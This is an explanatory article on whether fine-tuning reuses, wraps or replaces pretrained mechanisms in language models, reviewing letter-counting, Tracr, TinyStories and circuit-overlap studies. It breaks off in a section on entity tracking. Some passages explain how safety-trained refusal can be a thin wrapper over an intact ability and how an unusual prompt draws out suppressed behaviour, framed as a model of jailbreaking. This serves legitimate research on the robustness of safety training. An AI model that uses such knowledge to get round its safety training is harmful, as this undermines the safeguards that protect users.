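# When fine-tuning reuses a pretrained mechanism and when it replaces it

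## What reuse, wrapping and replacement mean, and how each is detected

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Its developers train it in stages. During pretraining, they adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on an enormous body of text. During fine-tuning, they continue training the same weights on a much smaller dataset to make the model better at something in particular, such as following instructions, solving sums or refusing dangerous requests. Each step also usually changes the weights less. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, use "fine-tuning" to mean training at a learning rate (the number that sets how far each step moves the weights) that is often ten to a thousand times lower than the pretraining average.

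The base model is the model before fine-tuning, and the mechanism of a behaviour is the internal computation that produces it. When a base model that was poor at sums becomes good at them, nobody can tell from its scores whether fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism built in pretraining, added a thin wrapper around it, or replaced it with another. The difference matters in practice. If a model refuses dangerous requests only because of a thin wrapper around an intact ability to answer them, then, as Jain and colleagues point out, someone who later fine-tunes it on a harmless-looking task may remove the wrapper by accident.

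### Parts and tools

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the information at each position separately using thousands of simple units called neurons. Heads and MLP blocks all read from a shared channel, the residual stream, and add their results back into it, so the output of any component can affect any later component. Activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular input, whereas its weights stay the same from input to input.

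A circuit is a small set of components that carries out one behaviour. Its nodes are the components, most often heads and MLP blocks, and its edges are the connections along which one node's output feeds another. To find a circuit, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, say "Compute: 47 + 63 =" and a different sum, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and watch how far the answer moves. That takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If a component $c$ has activation $a_c(x)$ on the original prompt and $a_c(x')$ on the altered one, its score is

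$$\left(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\right)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c},$$

the change in the activation times the sensitivity of the output measure $L$ to that activation. This is a straight-line approximation, and it goes wrong where the sensitivity happens to be near zero. A common refinement, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts.

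A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some fact about the input, such as how many times a letter occurs in it. If the probe succeeds, the activations hold that fact in an easily read form, though the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. These entries, called features, correspond to something a person can name, such as Python syntax or phrases of apology, more often than single neurons do, since a neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

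### A model that counts letters

Jain and colleagues took small transformers that counted how often the letter a occurs in a string and fine-tuned them to count b.

In reuse, the same components keep doing the same job, possibly more strongly. For example, the base model might count letters using a head that attends to every occurrence of whichever letter the prompt names and an MLP block that turns the result into a number. Fine-tuning then makes the head pick out b more reliably, and everything downstream works as before.

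Wrapping is easiest to see when the fine-tuning data have a flaw. If every string contains exactly one more b than a, a model that already counts a's can find the number of b's by counting the a's and adding one at the end. That small, localised addition is the wrapper, and it leaves the old ability intact. Jain and colleagues call an existing capability weakly relevant when a light transformation of it solves the new task only on the training examples, as in this example, and strongly relevant when the transformation solves the task in general.

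Replacement means that the model now counts b with a different computation, or that the old one can no longer be found. Other heads attend directly to b, and no layer encodes the number of a's.

All of these models would get full marks on the fine-tuning data. Strings without the one-extra-b regularity expose the wrapper in this example, because its answers go wrong on them, but a wrapper that happened to solve the task in general would pass. To separate the outcomes one has to look and intervene inside the model. In the idealised case the results should come out like this:

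| Test on the fine-tuned model | Reuse | Wrapping | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the old counting circuit alone on the new task | Correct count of b | Count of a, so one too low | No sensible answer |
| Train a probe to read off the number of a's, on prompts that ask for it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Delete the few neurons whose removal most helps counting a | Little to restore | Counting a comes back | Counting a stays lost |
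| Retrain briefly on counting a | Quick, if needed at all | Quick | As slow as for a model that never learned it |

No row of the table is enough by itself to distinguish reuse, wrapping and replacement. A successful probe is consistent with both reuse and wrapping, and an old circuit that fails on the new task is consistent with both wrapping and replacement. Retraining, which Jain and colleagues call reverse fine-tuning, also needs a control, since quick recovery might only mean that counting is easy to learn. They therefore gave the same retraining to a model pretrained to count b and compared the speeds. Real models don't always fit the table, because part of a circuit can survive while fine-tuning rebuilds the rest.

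### Measuring overlap, and what chance gives

In a large model, researchers have to find the circuit for a behaviour before fine-tuning, find it again afterwards, and compare the two. Node overlap is the share of the old circuit's components that also appear in the new circuit, and edge overlap is the same share for connections. Many papers instead use the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union, which is usually lower. Two circuits of equal size with half their components in common have a node overlap of 0.5 but a Jaccard index of 0.33.

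These percentages need a baseline. Say the model has $N$ components, of which the old circuit holds $K$ and the new circuit holds $n$, a fraction $p = n/N$. If the new circuit were a random draw, each old component would have probability $p$ of landing in it. The expected number of survivors is then $Kp$, and the expected fraction is $p$. A new circuit that covers half the model will "retain" half of any old circuit, whatever either of them does. The probability of exactly $k$ survivors follows the hypergeometric distribution,

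$$P(k) = \binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k} \Big/ \binom{N}{n},$$

and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes a significance test for circuit overlap on that basis.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 576 attention heads, on science questions. Its original circuit held 297 of those heads. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the new circuit covered 46.0% of all heads and kept about 52% of the old ones. After additional reinforcement learning (training on rewards for the model's own answers), it covered 51.4% of all heads and kept about 68% of the old ones. A randomly chosen circuit would, on average, keep the same share of the old heads as it covers of all heads, so the overlap was six points above chance after supervised fine-tuning and nearly seventeen points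 above after reinforcement learning. Random overlap would vary by about two points, so even the six-point excess is unlikely to be luck, but it is weak evidence that half the old mechanism survived.

These graphs have many more edges than nodes, so the overlap expected by chance is much smaller for edges. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026), a study of us-versus-them bias, uses a graph of GPT-2 Small with 32,491 candidate edges. Two random sets of 300 edges from that graph overlap by 0.93% in simulation, close to the 0.92% (300/32,491) that the formula gives. For the bigger GPT-2 Large, the figure is 0.04%. Almost any reported edge overlap is therefore far above chance.

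Edge overlap can be low even when the model hasn't changed, because two searches in the same model need not return the same circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for different variants of a single task had mean Jaccard overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66 in their top-ranked edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports pairs of circuits for the same task whose nodes overlapped by 49 to 67% but whose edges overlapped by only 4 to 6%, also measured as intersection over union. Low edge overlap after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of replacement, since the model may have had several adequate circuits for the task before fine-tuning.

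*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, in which a number in a prompt pulls a later estimate toward it. Base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models shared 64 to 66% of their top-ranked edges, while circuits for low and high anchors within a single model shared 66 to 71%. By this measure, instruction tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than switching between low and high anchors did.

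Faithfulness measures how well a circuit performs the task, rather than which heads belong to it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) defines it as $F(C)/F(M)$, where $F(C)$ is the model's accuracy when the heads in circuit $C$ work normally and every other head is fixed at its average output, and $F(M)$ is the accuracy of the whole model $M$. If the base model's circuit is run unaltered inside the fine-tuned model and scores near 1, the old components still suffice for the task. Such a score is unlikely to arise by chance, because ten random circuits with the same number of heads had almost zero accuracy in the paper's experiments.

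The faithfulness of the new circuit in the new model does not show whether the old circuit survived. Rojas Nunez and colleagues report faithfulness values of 1.02, 1.04 and 1.12 for the base, supervised and reinforcement-trained models, each measured with its own circuit. This confirms only that the search found a sufficient circuit in each model.

Sufficiency also doesn't establish whether each component does the same job as before. Prakash and colleagues tested this with desiderata-based component masking, which uses pairs of prompts that differ in one chosen respect to find the components that carry that piece of information. They applied it to the base model and the fine-tuned models, then compared the components' roles. To learn why the fine-tuned models did better, they used cross-model activation patching, copying activations from a fine-tuned model into the base model to see which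 step of the circuit had improved.

### Components that take part in everything

Even an overlap far above chance can mislead, because some components are active in nearly every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters for six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying which of two named people receives an object, copying a colour from a passage, and two sets of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half the examples.

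With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of a single example's circuit came from the task circuit. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are therefore consistent within a task but hardly specific to it. Li and Subramani found that knocking out a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out a different task's circuit. The circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, which means that circuits of equal size would share about seven in ten components. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

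Li and Subramani call their consistency measure Reuse@P, where P is the share of examples in which a component must recur. The name is misleading here because the measure compares examples within one model whose weights do not change. Their 88.6% result is therefore no evidence that any mechanism survives training.

Li and Subramani's results affect how to read overlap before and after fine-tuning. If addition and science questions use largely the same components in one model, then a fine-tuned model could keep most of the old circuit and still solve its task by a quite different computation, because the shared components are general machinery. This is an inference, since they measured overlap between tasks, not between a base model and its fine-tuned version. It suggests comparing against the old circuit's overlap with the circuit for an unrelated task, which is a stricter baseline than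 the random draw.

The search method also affects which circuit is found. Li and Subramani repeated the whole analysis with relevance patching (RelP), which is related to attribution patching but computes the sensitivities differently. Overlap between tasks fell to about 0.38, and the gap between the effects of knocking out a task's own circuit and another task's circuit rose to 5.4 points. For the same task and model, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23. Using one method on the base model and the other on the fine-tuned model would therefore suggest replacement even if the mechanism had not changed.

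### Neurons, features and whole activations

At the level of single neurons, the error is in the opposite direction. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits were task-specific, with a 29.4-point gap between the effects of knocking out a task's own circuit and knocking out another task's. But the neurons that recurred across examples made up a median of only 3.9% of each example's circuit.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares circuits of 200 neurons in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. For refusing requests, recalling capital cities and making verbs agree with their subjects, between 8.5% and 29% of the neurons in the tuned model's circuit were also in the base model's. The neurons stayed concentrated in the same layers. The paper's interpretation is that fine-tuning replaces the circuit but preserves the layer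 pattern. Two random sets of 200 from more than 100,000 neurons would share well under 1%, so some of the base circuit did carry over. And if neuron circuits also vary between examples in an unchanged model, fine-tuning may not be responsible for all of the turnover. Repeating the search in the base model on fresh examples would show how much of the turnover comes from the choice of examples.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, met a similar split without looking for circuits at all. He fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on logical inference between sentences, school mathematics, refusal of harmful requests, and calls to software tools. The tool task had 50 training examples and the others 2,000 each. On held-out text he then compared activations before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors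 point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Finally he passed both sets of activations through an SAE trained on the original model and compared the resulting features in the same manner. At layer 22 of 26 the similarities came out as follows:

| Fine-tuning task | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
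| Refusal | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(For logical inference, the paper's introduction gives 0.509 instead of 0.557, but the direction is the same.) Both measures stayed higher in the early layers, and the measure for features was at least 0.874 at layer 7.

Someone looking only at the raw activations of these models would lean towards reuse, while someone looking only at their features would lean towards replacement. A conclusion about fine-tuning therefore means little unless we know whether the unit measured was a layer, head, edge, neuron or feature.

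Part of Chopra's gap comes from the scales themselves. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 are 16 degrees apart and differ by more than a quarter of their length. The SAEs he used also set a feature to exactly zero whenever its signal falls below a threshold, so a modest shift can switch features on or off. Chopra reasons that because the SAE stays frozen, any change in its features reflects a real change in the model's representations. That seems right, but he reports no comparison with a random shift of the same size and no test of whether the altered features affect the model's answers. Some of his more detailed claims rest on very few features. For example, code-related features make up 40% of those that flipped at layer 22 after the logical-inference training, which is four out of ten. His results show that the model's representations changed, but they are as consistent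 with a wrapper as with a replacement.

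## How strongly the model already has the capability: controlled experiments

A capability can be strong in a model and still be of little use for a new task, because its relevance depends on how it relates to that task. Strength is a property of the base model, measured by how often pretraining required the capability or how easily a classifier can detect its result before fine-tuning. For example, a model that counted a's throughout pretraining has a strong capability, but counting a's helps it count b's only if the two counts are correlated in the data.

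Nobody knows how often a commercial model's pretraining text required a particular skill. Much of the evidence on capability strength therefore comes from small models that researchers trained from scratch or wrote by hand so that they could control it.

### A definition of capability

Jain and colleagues split every input into two parts, $x = (x_i, x_d)$. The identifier $x_i$ names the job, such as "count b", and $x_d$ is the material to work on, such as a string of letters. A capability $\mathcal{C}$ is then a function $f_{\mathcal{C}}$ from material to answers. A model $M$ with $L$ layers possesses the capability if, for every input whose identifier calls for it, there is some layer $l \le L$ at which

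$$\mathrm{Read}_l(M(x)) = f_{\mathcal{C}}(x_d),$$

where $\mathrm{Read}_l$ is a linear readout, in effect a linear probe on layer $l$. Because the layer need not be the last one, a model can possess a capability that never shows in its output. The definition also ties a capability to a range of inputs. An 8-bit adder can add, in this sense, although it gives wrong answers for larger numbers.

A wrapped capability is $g \circ f_{\mathcal{C}}$, the old answer followed by a transformation $g$ that the model learns in fine-tuning. The capability is strongly relevant if $g \circ f_{\mathcal{C}}$ is correct on the whole new task, and weakly relevant if it is correct on all the fine-tuning examples but not on the rest of the task. Jain and colleagues give the example of continuing a film review in the same spirit. Recognising sentiment is strongly relevant to that task, but spotting negative words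 is only weakly relevant, since a reviewer who writes that a film was "definitely not bad" liked it.

Under this definition a model either has a capability or lacks it. Jain and colleagues introduced degrees of strength by varying how often the pretraining data asked the model to count the target letter. They call the rare-letter condition "weakly relevant", which mixes the strength of a capability with its relevance to the task. They reason that a model that hardly ever counted b's can only fall back on counting a's, which is weakly relevant, while a model that often counted b's already has the right capability.

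### Counting letters in strings from a grammar

Jain and colleagues generated strings of a's, b's and c's from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which expands a starting symbol into a string by applying randomly chosen rules. They put markers naming a task and a letter in front of 250-letter samples. A six-layer transformer with about 3 million weights learned five kinds of task: counting a letter over the last 40 positions, counting a pair of letters, finding the sixth occurrence of a letter, finding the sixth occurrence of a pair, and naming the letter at a given position.

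Jain and colleagues pretrained models for 200,000 steps, with 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the questions about counting the letter b and 99.9%, 90% or 50%, respectively, about counting a. They then fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps on counting b alone. They planted a shortcut in 0, 50, 80 or 100% of the fine-tuning strings by making b occur exactly once more than a. Accuracy on strings without the shortcut shows whether the model counts the b's or counts the a's and adds one.

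The main text gives the fine-tuning learning rates as 10 and 100 times below the average pretraining rate. The appendix lists them as $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$ against a pretraining rate of $10^{-3}$, which warms up from zero and then decays, so the real gap was probably wider. These are the percentages of correct b counts on strings without the shortcut:

| Share of b in pretraining | Learning rate | Before fine-tuning | No shortcut | Shortcut in 50% | Shortcut in 80% | Shortcut in 100% |
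|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10^{-5}$ | 27.1 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 85.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.1% | $10^{-6}$ | 27.1 | 51.8 | 23.7 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| 10% | $10^{-5}$ | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 3.6 |
| 10% | $10^{-6}$ | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 30.5 |
| 30% | $10^{-5}$ | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.6 |
| 30% | $10^{-6}$ | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 73.9 |

A model that could already count b's did not use the shortcut even when it held in 80% of strings. For the model that had rarely counted b's, the result depended on the learning rate. At the higher rate, it mostly learned the real task unless the shortcut held in every string. At the lower rate, it did not learn the task properly even on clean data. When the shortcut held in 80% of strings at that rate, the model relied on it, scoring 99.7% on strings where the shortcut held and 8.9% on strings where it didn't.

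At a third, larger rate of $10^{-4}$, the weak model reached 99.8% despite a shortcut in 80% of the strings. Larger updates can therefore overcome a weak pretrained capability, at least in a model this small. A perfect shortcut lowered the accuracy of every model at every rate, but the strongest model still scored 73.9% at the lowest rate. The stronger models also kept counting correctly for longer. After 1,000 steps at $10^{-5}$, the model with 30% b still counted correctly 90.1% of the time, the 10% model 58.3%, and the 0.1% model not at all.

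A model with 99.9% accuracy has little error left to correct, but it may still have changed its method because strings with the planted shortcut were slightly unfamiliar, so fine-tuning only on them left it something to learn. After a brief, gentle fine-tuning on data without the shortcut, the 10% and 30% models scored only 84% and 95% on strings that had it.

How often a skill appears in pretraining seems to matter because it makes the model competent at that skill. Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned models after only 50,000 steps of pretraining, when the model that saw b in 10% of its questions counted it correctly only 15.8% of the time. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate with a shortcut in 80% of the strings, its accuracy was 12.3%, compared with 99.3% for the model with the same share of b and four times the pretraining. Even a fairly common skill can therefore be weak early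 in pretraining, though a rare one can become strong with enough training.

These starting scores also limit the evidence that fine-tuning amplifies a strong capability. The two stronger models in the table began at 99.9% accuracy on b, which left almost no room to improve, so their results show that the capability survived and stayed in use. Jain and colleagues write that accuracy on b started low and that the models learned to count it during fine-tuning. That is true of the 0.1% model and of some models with short pretraining, but not of these two.

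Retention of the old skill followed the same order. At the higher rate, with the shortcut in 80% of the strings, accuracy at counting a's in strings without the shortcut fell to 6.6% in the 0.1% model, 34.6% in the 10% model and 87.4% in the 30% model. A second task, finding the sixth occurrence of a letter, gave similar results. With a perfect shortcut and the lower rate, the three models scored 4.5%, 70.7% and 94.5%.

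### Neurons and probes

To find the wrapper, Jain and colleagues used pruning, which means setting parts of the network to zero. Removing a weight $w$ changes $L$, the error on counting a, by roughly $-w\,\partial L/\partial w$. They ranked the neurons by $w\,\partial L/\partial w$ and deleted the top-ranked ones all at once.

In models with a weak b capability that were fine-tuned at a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's, and accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell by a corresponding amount. Some improvement on a's is expected, because the search selects neurons whose removal helps with that task. But the small number of neurons needed and the loss of the new behaviour support the wrapper explanation, since deleting a dozen neurons would not bring back an algorithm the model had forgotten.

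Wrappers formed more readily at lower learning rates. At $10^{-4}$, the weak model learned a wrapper only when the shortcut worked on every fine-tuning example. At $10^{-5}$, it also learned one when the shortcut worked on a smaller share of examples, and at $10^{-6}$ it learned one at every share tested.

Jain and colleagues trained a linear probe on the residual stream after each of the six layers to predict the number of a's. In most conditions, the probes did about as well at each layer as they had on the base model. They did worse when the model had a weak b capability and the learning rate was $10^{-5}$, so in that condition fine-tuning had damaged the old computation as well as covering it. Brief retraining on counting a's gave results consistent with the probes, restoring the skill within 1,000 steps in the strong models and about 3,000 in the weak one, compared with 4,500 for the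 control.

When the pretrained capability was strong, the fine-tuned model could also stop showing the old skill under one prompt but still show it under another. In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues used three interchangeable markers for the counting task. In pretraining, one marker appeared with every letter and the other two only with a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's, always using the general marker. Afterwards it could no longer count a's when the prompt contained the general marker, but it still counted them perfectly with either a-only marker, provided that b had been common enough in pretraining. Even with the general marker, a probe could read the number of a's from the middle layers. Jain and colleagues use this as a model of jailbreaking, in which an unusual prompt draws out behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

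Strength therefore predicts both whether a fine-tuned model will reuse a capability and which one it will reuse. When the 0.1% model followed the shortcut, it relied heavily on its excellent pretrained ability to count a's.

### A model with a capability written in by hand

In the grammar experiments, training determined how the models counted. To start from a known mechanism, Jain and colleagues used Tracr, which translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Their program counted a's, and the attention map showed every position attending only to the a's. The model could therefore count a's exactly but had no capability to count b's.

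They used stochastic gradient descent to fine-tune this model on counting b, so its learning rates are not comparable with those of the grammar models, which used a different optimiser. At a learning rate of $10^{-2}$ and with no shortcut in the data, the model scored 98.8% on strings without the shortcut and began to attend to the b's. It still attended to the a's, so the new computation developed alongside the old one. With a perfect shortcut at the same rate, it scored 98.3% on strings with the shortcut and 0.2% on strings without it, and it barely attended to the b's.

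At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, attention stayed on the a's whether or not there was a shortcut. On data without one, the model scored only 27.2%. Attention therefore changed only with the larger rate and without a perfect shortcut. The clearest replacement in the paper occurred at $10^{-1}$, where the model learned to count b's completely but lost the attention pattern for counting a's, and retraining at a low rate did not restore it.

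Jain and colleagues found by pruning that the wrapper here was very small. When they deleted a single weight from a model fine-tuned on the shortcut, its accuracy at counting a's rose by more than 60%. They plotted the pruned model's predictions to check that it wasn't just giving one common answer, and the predictions still covered several different counts.

A second compiled program found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in its first layer and reading off the fifth in its last. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to return a letter of a different rank, which requires the same sorting and a change only to the reading. On data without a shortcut, accuracy was 91.1% at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, 28.5% at $10^{-3}$, 52.6% at $10^{-2}$ and 99.3% at $10^{-1}$. At the smallest rate, the model kept the sorting and changed the reading, which is reuse. Fine-tuning at the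 middle rates damaged the sorting without replacing it with anything as good. The largest rate also damaged the sorting, but the model still learned the task.

A small learning rate preserves the old mechanism in both programs. This helps when the mechanism is strongly relevant, as sorting was, and hinders fine-tuning when it isn't.

### How easily a feature can be extracted

Before these experiments, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) approached strength differently in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They started from a puzzle about BERT, an early pretrained language model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the sentences share all their words. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over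 90% accuracy, so the model had the better feature but did not use it after fine-tuning.

Lovering and colleagues define a target feature $t$, which always determines the correct label, and a spurious feature $s$, which usually accompanies it in training. The evidence against $s$ is the share of training examples in which $s$ appears without $t$. They measure how extractable a feature is by its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs. They split the data into successive blocks $B_1, B_2, \dots$ and train a classifier $p_{i-1}$ on everything before block $i$. The total cost is

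$$\mathrm{MDL} = \sum_i -\log_2 p_{i-1}\left(y_{B_i} \mid x_{B_i}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is a uniform guess. If a classifier learns the feature quickly, it predicts the later blocks well and the total is small. The relative extractability of the target is $\mathrm{MDL}(s)/\mathrm{MDL}(t)$, which is above 1 when the target is the easier of the two.

Lovering and colleagues train the whole network when they compute extractability, so the measure is less like a linear probe than it may appear. It is closer to how quickly fine-tuning would find the feature if nothing competed with it, which makes it a natural predictor of fine-tuning but a less direct measure of what the base model contains.

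A first test used a small recurrent network with no pretraining and sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was equally simple, the presence of the number 1, the network learned to use it once 0.1% of the examples contained a 2 without a 1. A harder target was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took about 398,000 bits to describe, compared with 370 for the spurious feature. With that target, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large part of the data contradicted it.

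They then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and a recurrent network that used GloVe, an older set of word vectors, to tell grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences. They tested twenty pairs of features, each with a target feature and a spurious one. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model was almost perfect (an F-score above 0.99).

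The models needed less counterevidence when the target was more extractable relative to the spurious feature. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for the GloVe network and −0.50 for GPT-2. The target's own extractability was a much weaker predictor, with correlations from 0.48 for T5 down to −0.08 for GPT-2. In BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, the spurious feature's extractability was a better predictor than the target's.

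These correlations are moderate to strong. Each model has twenty data points, which come from three grammatical constructions and were all generated from the same templates. T5 needed more counterexamples than the other models, perhaps because Lovering and colleagues gave it a classification layer, while its pretraining used a text-to-text format. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that the link is causal.

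When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, the pretrained models used the target even without counterexamples. This seems to conflict with the grammar experiment, where even a model that counted b's with 99.9% accuracy used a perfect shortcut instead after fine-tuning. Relative extractability may explain the difference. The shortcut relied on counting a's. In every condition, pretraining had required counting a's more often than counting b's, so the target capability never had the advantage. Jain and colleagues did not measure description lengths, so this remains a conjecture. Unlike Lovering and colleagues, however, they changed the strength of a capability directly, through pretraining, and saw the outcome of fine-tuning change with it.

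*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found experimentally that training on rewards favours more extractable features, as training on labelled examples does. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) responds to the objection that ordinary probing can give paradoxical results, and proposes treating a probe as a measure of which tasks a representation makes easy to learn. Under that view, a model may have a capability that a probe fails to find, and fine-tuning may not use one that a probe does find.

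### When pretraining leaves nothing to transfer

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) include the extreme case in which the base model has no usable capability. They added a small box to photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten kinds of object, and the box's position indicated the class. They trained image classifiers on data in which a chosen share of the images had the box, then fine-tuned them on images without it.

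They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their predictions unchanged. A network that ignores the box and one that depends on it are dissimilar, even if both do well on the training data. They also compared networks before and after fine-tuning by measuring accuracy along the straight line between the two sets of weights. When accuracy collapsed in the middle, the two networks depended on different features of the input.

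Fine-tuning at small and medium learning rates usually left the network dependent on the box. In one set of runs, 60% of the pretraining images contained the box, and Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned at a small rate on 2,500 clean images. The fine-tuned network could recognise objects in clean images, with 75.8% accuracy, but it still relied on the box when one was present. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when they put boxes back in random places, and when they swapped the photograph and kept the box, the network's prediction followed the box 90.1% of the time.

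As the box became more reliable in pretraining, the network learned less about the objects, and its clean accuracy after the same fine-tuning fell from 75.8% with 60% of images boxed to 64.7% with 90%. When the box was perfectly predictive, the network learned nothing about the objects. It had no "transferable mechanisms" for clean images, so fine-tuning changed the mechanism at every learning rate, even a small one. High learning rates also changed the mechanism in networks that had transferable mechanisms, but Lubana and colleagues warn that such rates are likely to distort the useful features too, which wastes the pretraining.

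Lubana and colleagues also replaced a mechanism on purpose, using a training objective that pushes the fine-tuned network's weights away from any straight-line connection with the original network and makes its representations of images with and without the box more similar. In the 60% condition, the network scored 74.1% on clean images and 73.4% with randomly placed boxes, and it followed the box only 8.75% of the time after the photograph changed. It lost almost no accuracy on clean images, so they did not require the box, and ordinary fine-tuning had kept the network's reliance on it for some other reason.

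They define a mechanism in terms of which input properties affect the output, which is looser than defining it as a set of components doing a job. If fine-tuning changes a network's dependence on the box, the computation must have changed in some way, but if the dependence stays the same, the components could still have been rearranged. The result therefore supports replacement at zero strength better than it supports reuse at higher strength. It comes from image networks and was not tested on language.

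### From toy grammars to stories

The wrappers and the clear effect of capability strength may come from the simplicity of the setup. The model learned five tasks from a grammar, each with its own marker and an unambiguous answer, and had few other capabilities that could interfere. Skills in a large language model overlap, share components and are triggered by ordinary wording. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they do not expect every capability of a real model to fit their definition.

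They replied with a test on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote from instructions. They pretrained a 12-layer model with 91 million weights to write stories with requested features, such as a twist, a moral or a bad ending, then fine-tuned it to stop producing twists. One method left out all stories with twists. Another also put the request for a twist in front of stories that had none, and a third replaced requests for foreshadowing, an unrelated feature, with requests for a twist. A control model had never seen a story with a twist.

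Linear probes showed that the fine-tuned models still represented whether a story had a twist nearly as well as the base model did, and much better than the control, though the higher fine-tuning rate removed somewhat more of this information. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, 44 to 88% of the fine-tuned models' stories contained one, compared with 31% of the control's. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, with twists in 81% of its stories compared with 75 to 94% for the fine-tuned models.

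The retraining result is weaker than it looks. Before any retraining, the classifier that labelled the stories still found a twist in 12% to 69% of those from the fine-tuned models, so in some runs there was little to recover. The probes are better evidence that the ability persisted. The experiment shows that wrapping happens outside toy grammars, but it compared only a model that had the ability with one that never did. It therefore does not show that a weaker skill would have led the story model to wrap something else, which is the main finding of the grammar experiment.

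More recent work on larger models has looked for cases where fine-tuning brings out a capability the model already has. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) describes "latent capability resurfacing", where a pretrained model improves on benchmarks after fine-tuning on weak text it generated itself. The training contains no task prompts, rewards or answers from a stronger teacher, so the improvement can only come from the interaction between the model and its own output. In experiments with Pythia, a family of open models, the fine-tuned models also reproduced passages from their training data word for word much less often, while their task performance held steady or rose, so rote memorisation is unlikely to explain the improvement.

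The gains also depended on the match between the model and the source of the text. A corpus that helped one model did not necessarily help another, which is hard to explain if the data were simply teaching a new skill. This doesn't identify the mechanism. It is consistent with the grammar experiment's finding that what a model gains from fine-tuning depends on what it could nearly do before, but it doesn't measure how close the model was.

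## Existing competence in real language models: entity tracking, arithmetic and cue-following

In the grammar experiments, Jain and colleagues controlled the strength of a capability by choosing how often the pretraining data required it. Researchers can't do that for a published language model, so they have compared tasks the base model already does fairly well with tasks it mostly fails. If strength matters in real models as it did in small ones, fine-tuning should keep the existing mechanism for tasks the model can already do and be more likely to build a new one for the rest.

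### Entity tracking, where the base model mostly succeeds

Entity tracking means matching the facts in a text to the things they describe. Prakash and colleagues tested a simple form of it with prompts that put seven objects in seven boxes, as in "the cup is in Box K, the map is in Box R", and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box R contains the". The object comes before the box in the statements but after it in the unfinished sentence, so the model can't answer by finding the longest matching phrase and copying what follows. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14% accuracy.

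"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" compares Meta's base model Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations shared by users, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on synthetic arithmetic. Goat used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, while FLoat retrained all the weights. Both arithmetic models were better than Llama-7B at tracking which object was in which box, although their fine-tuning data had nothing to do with boxes.

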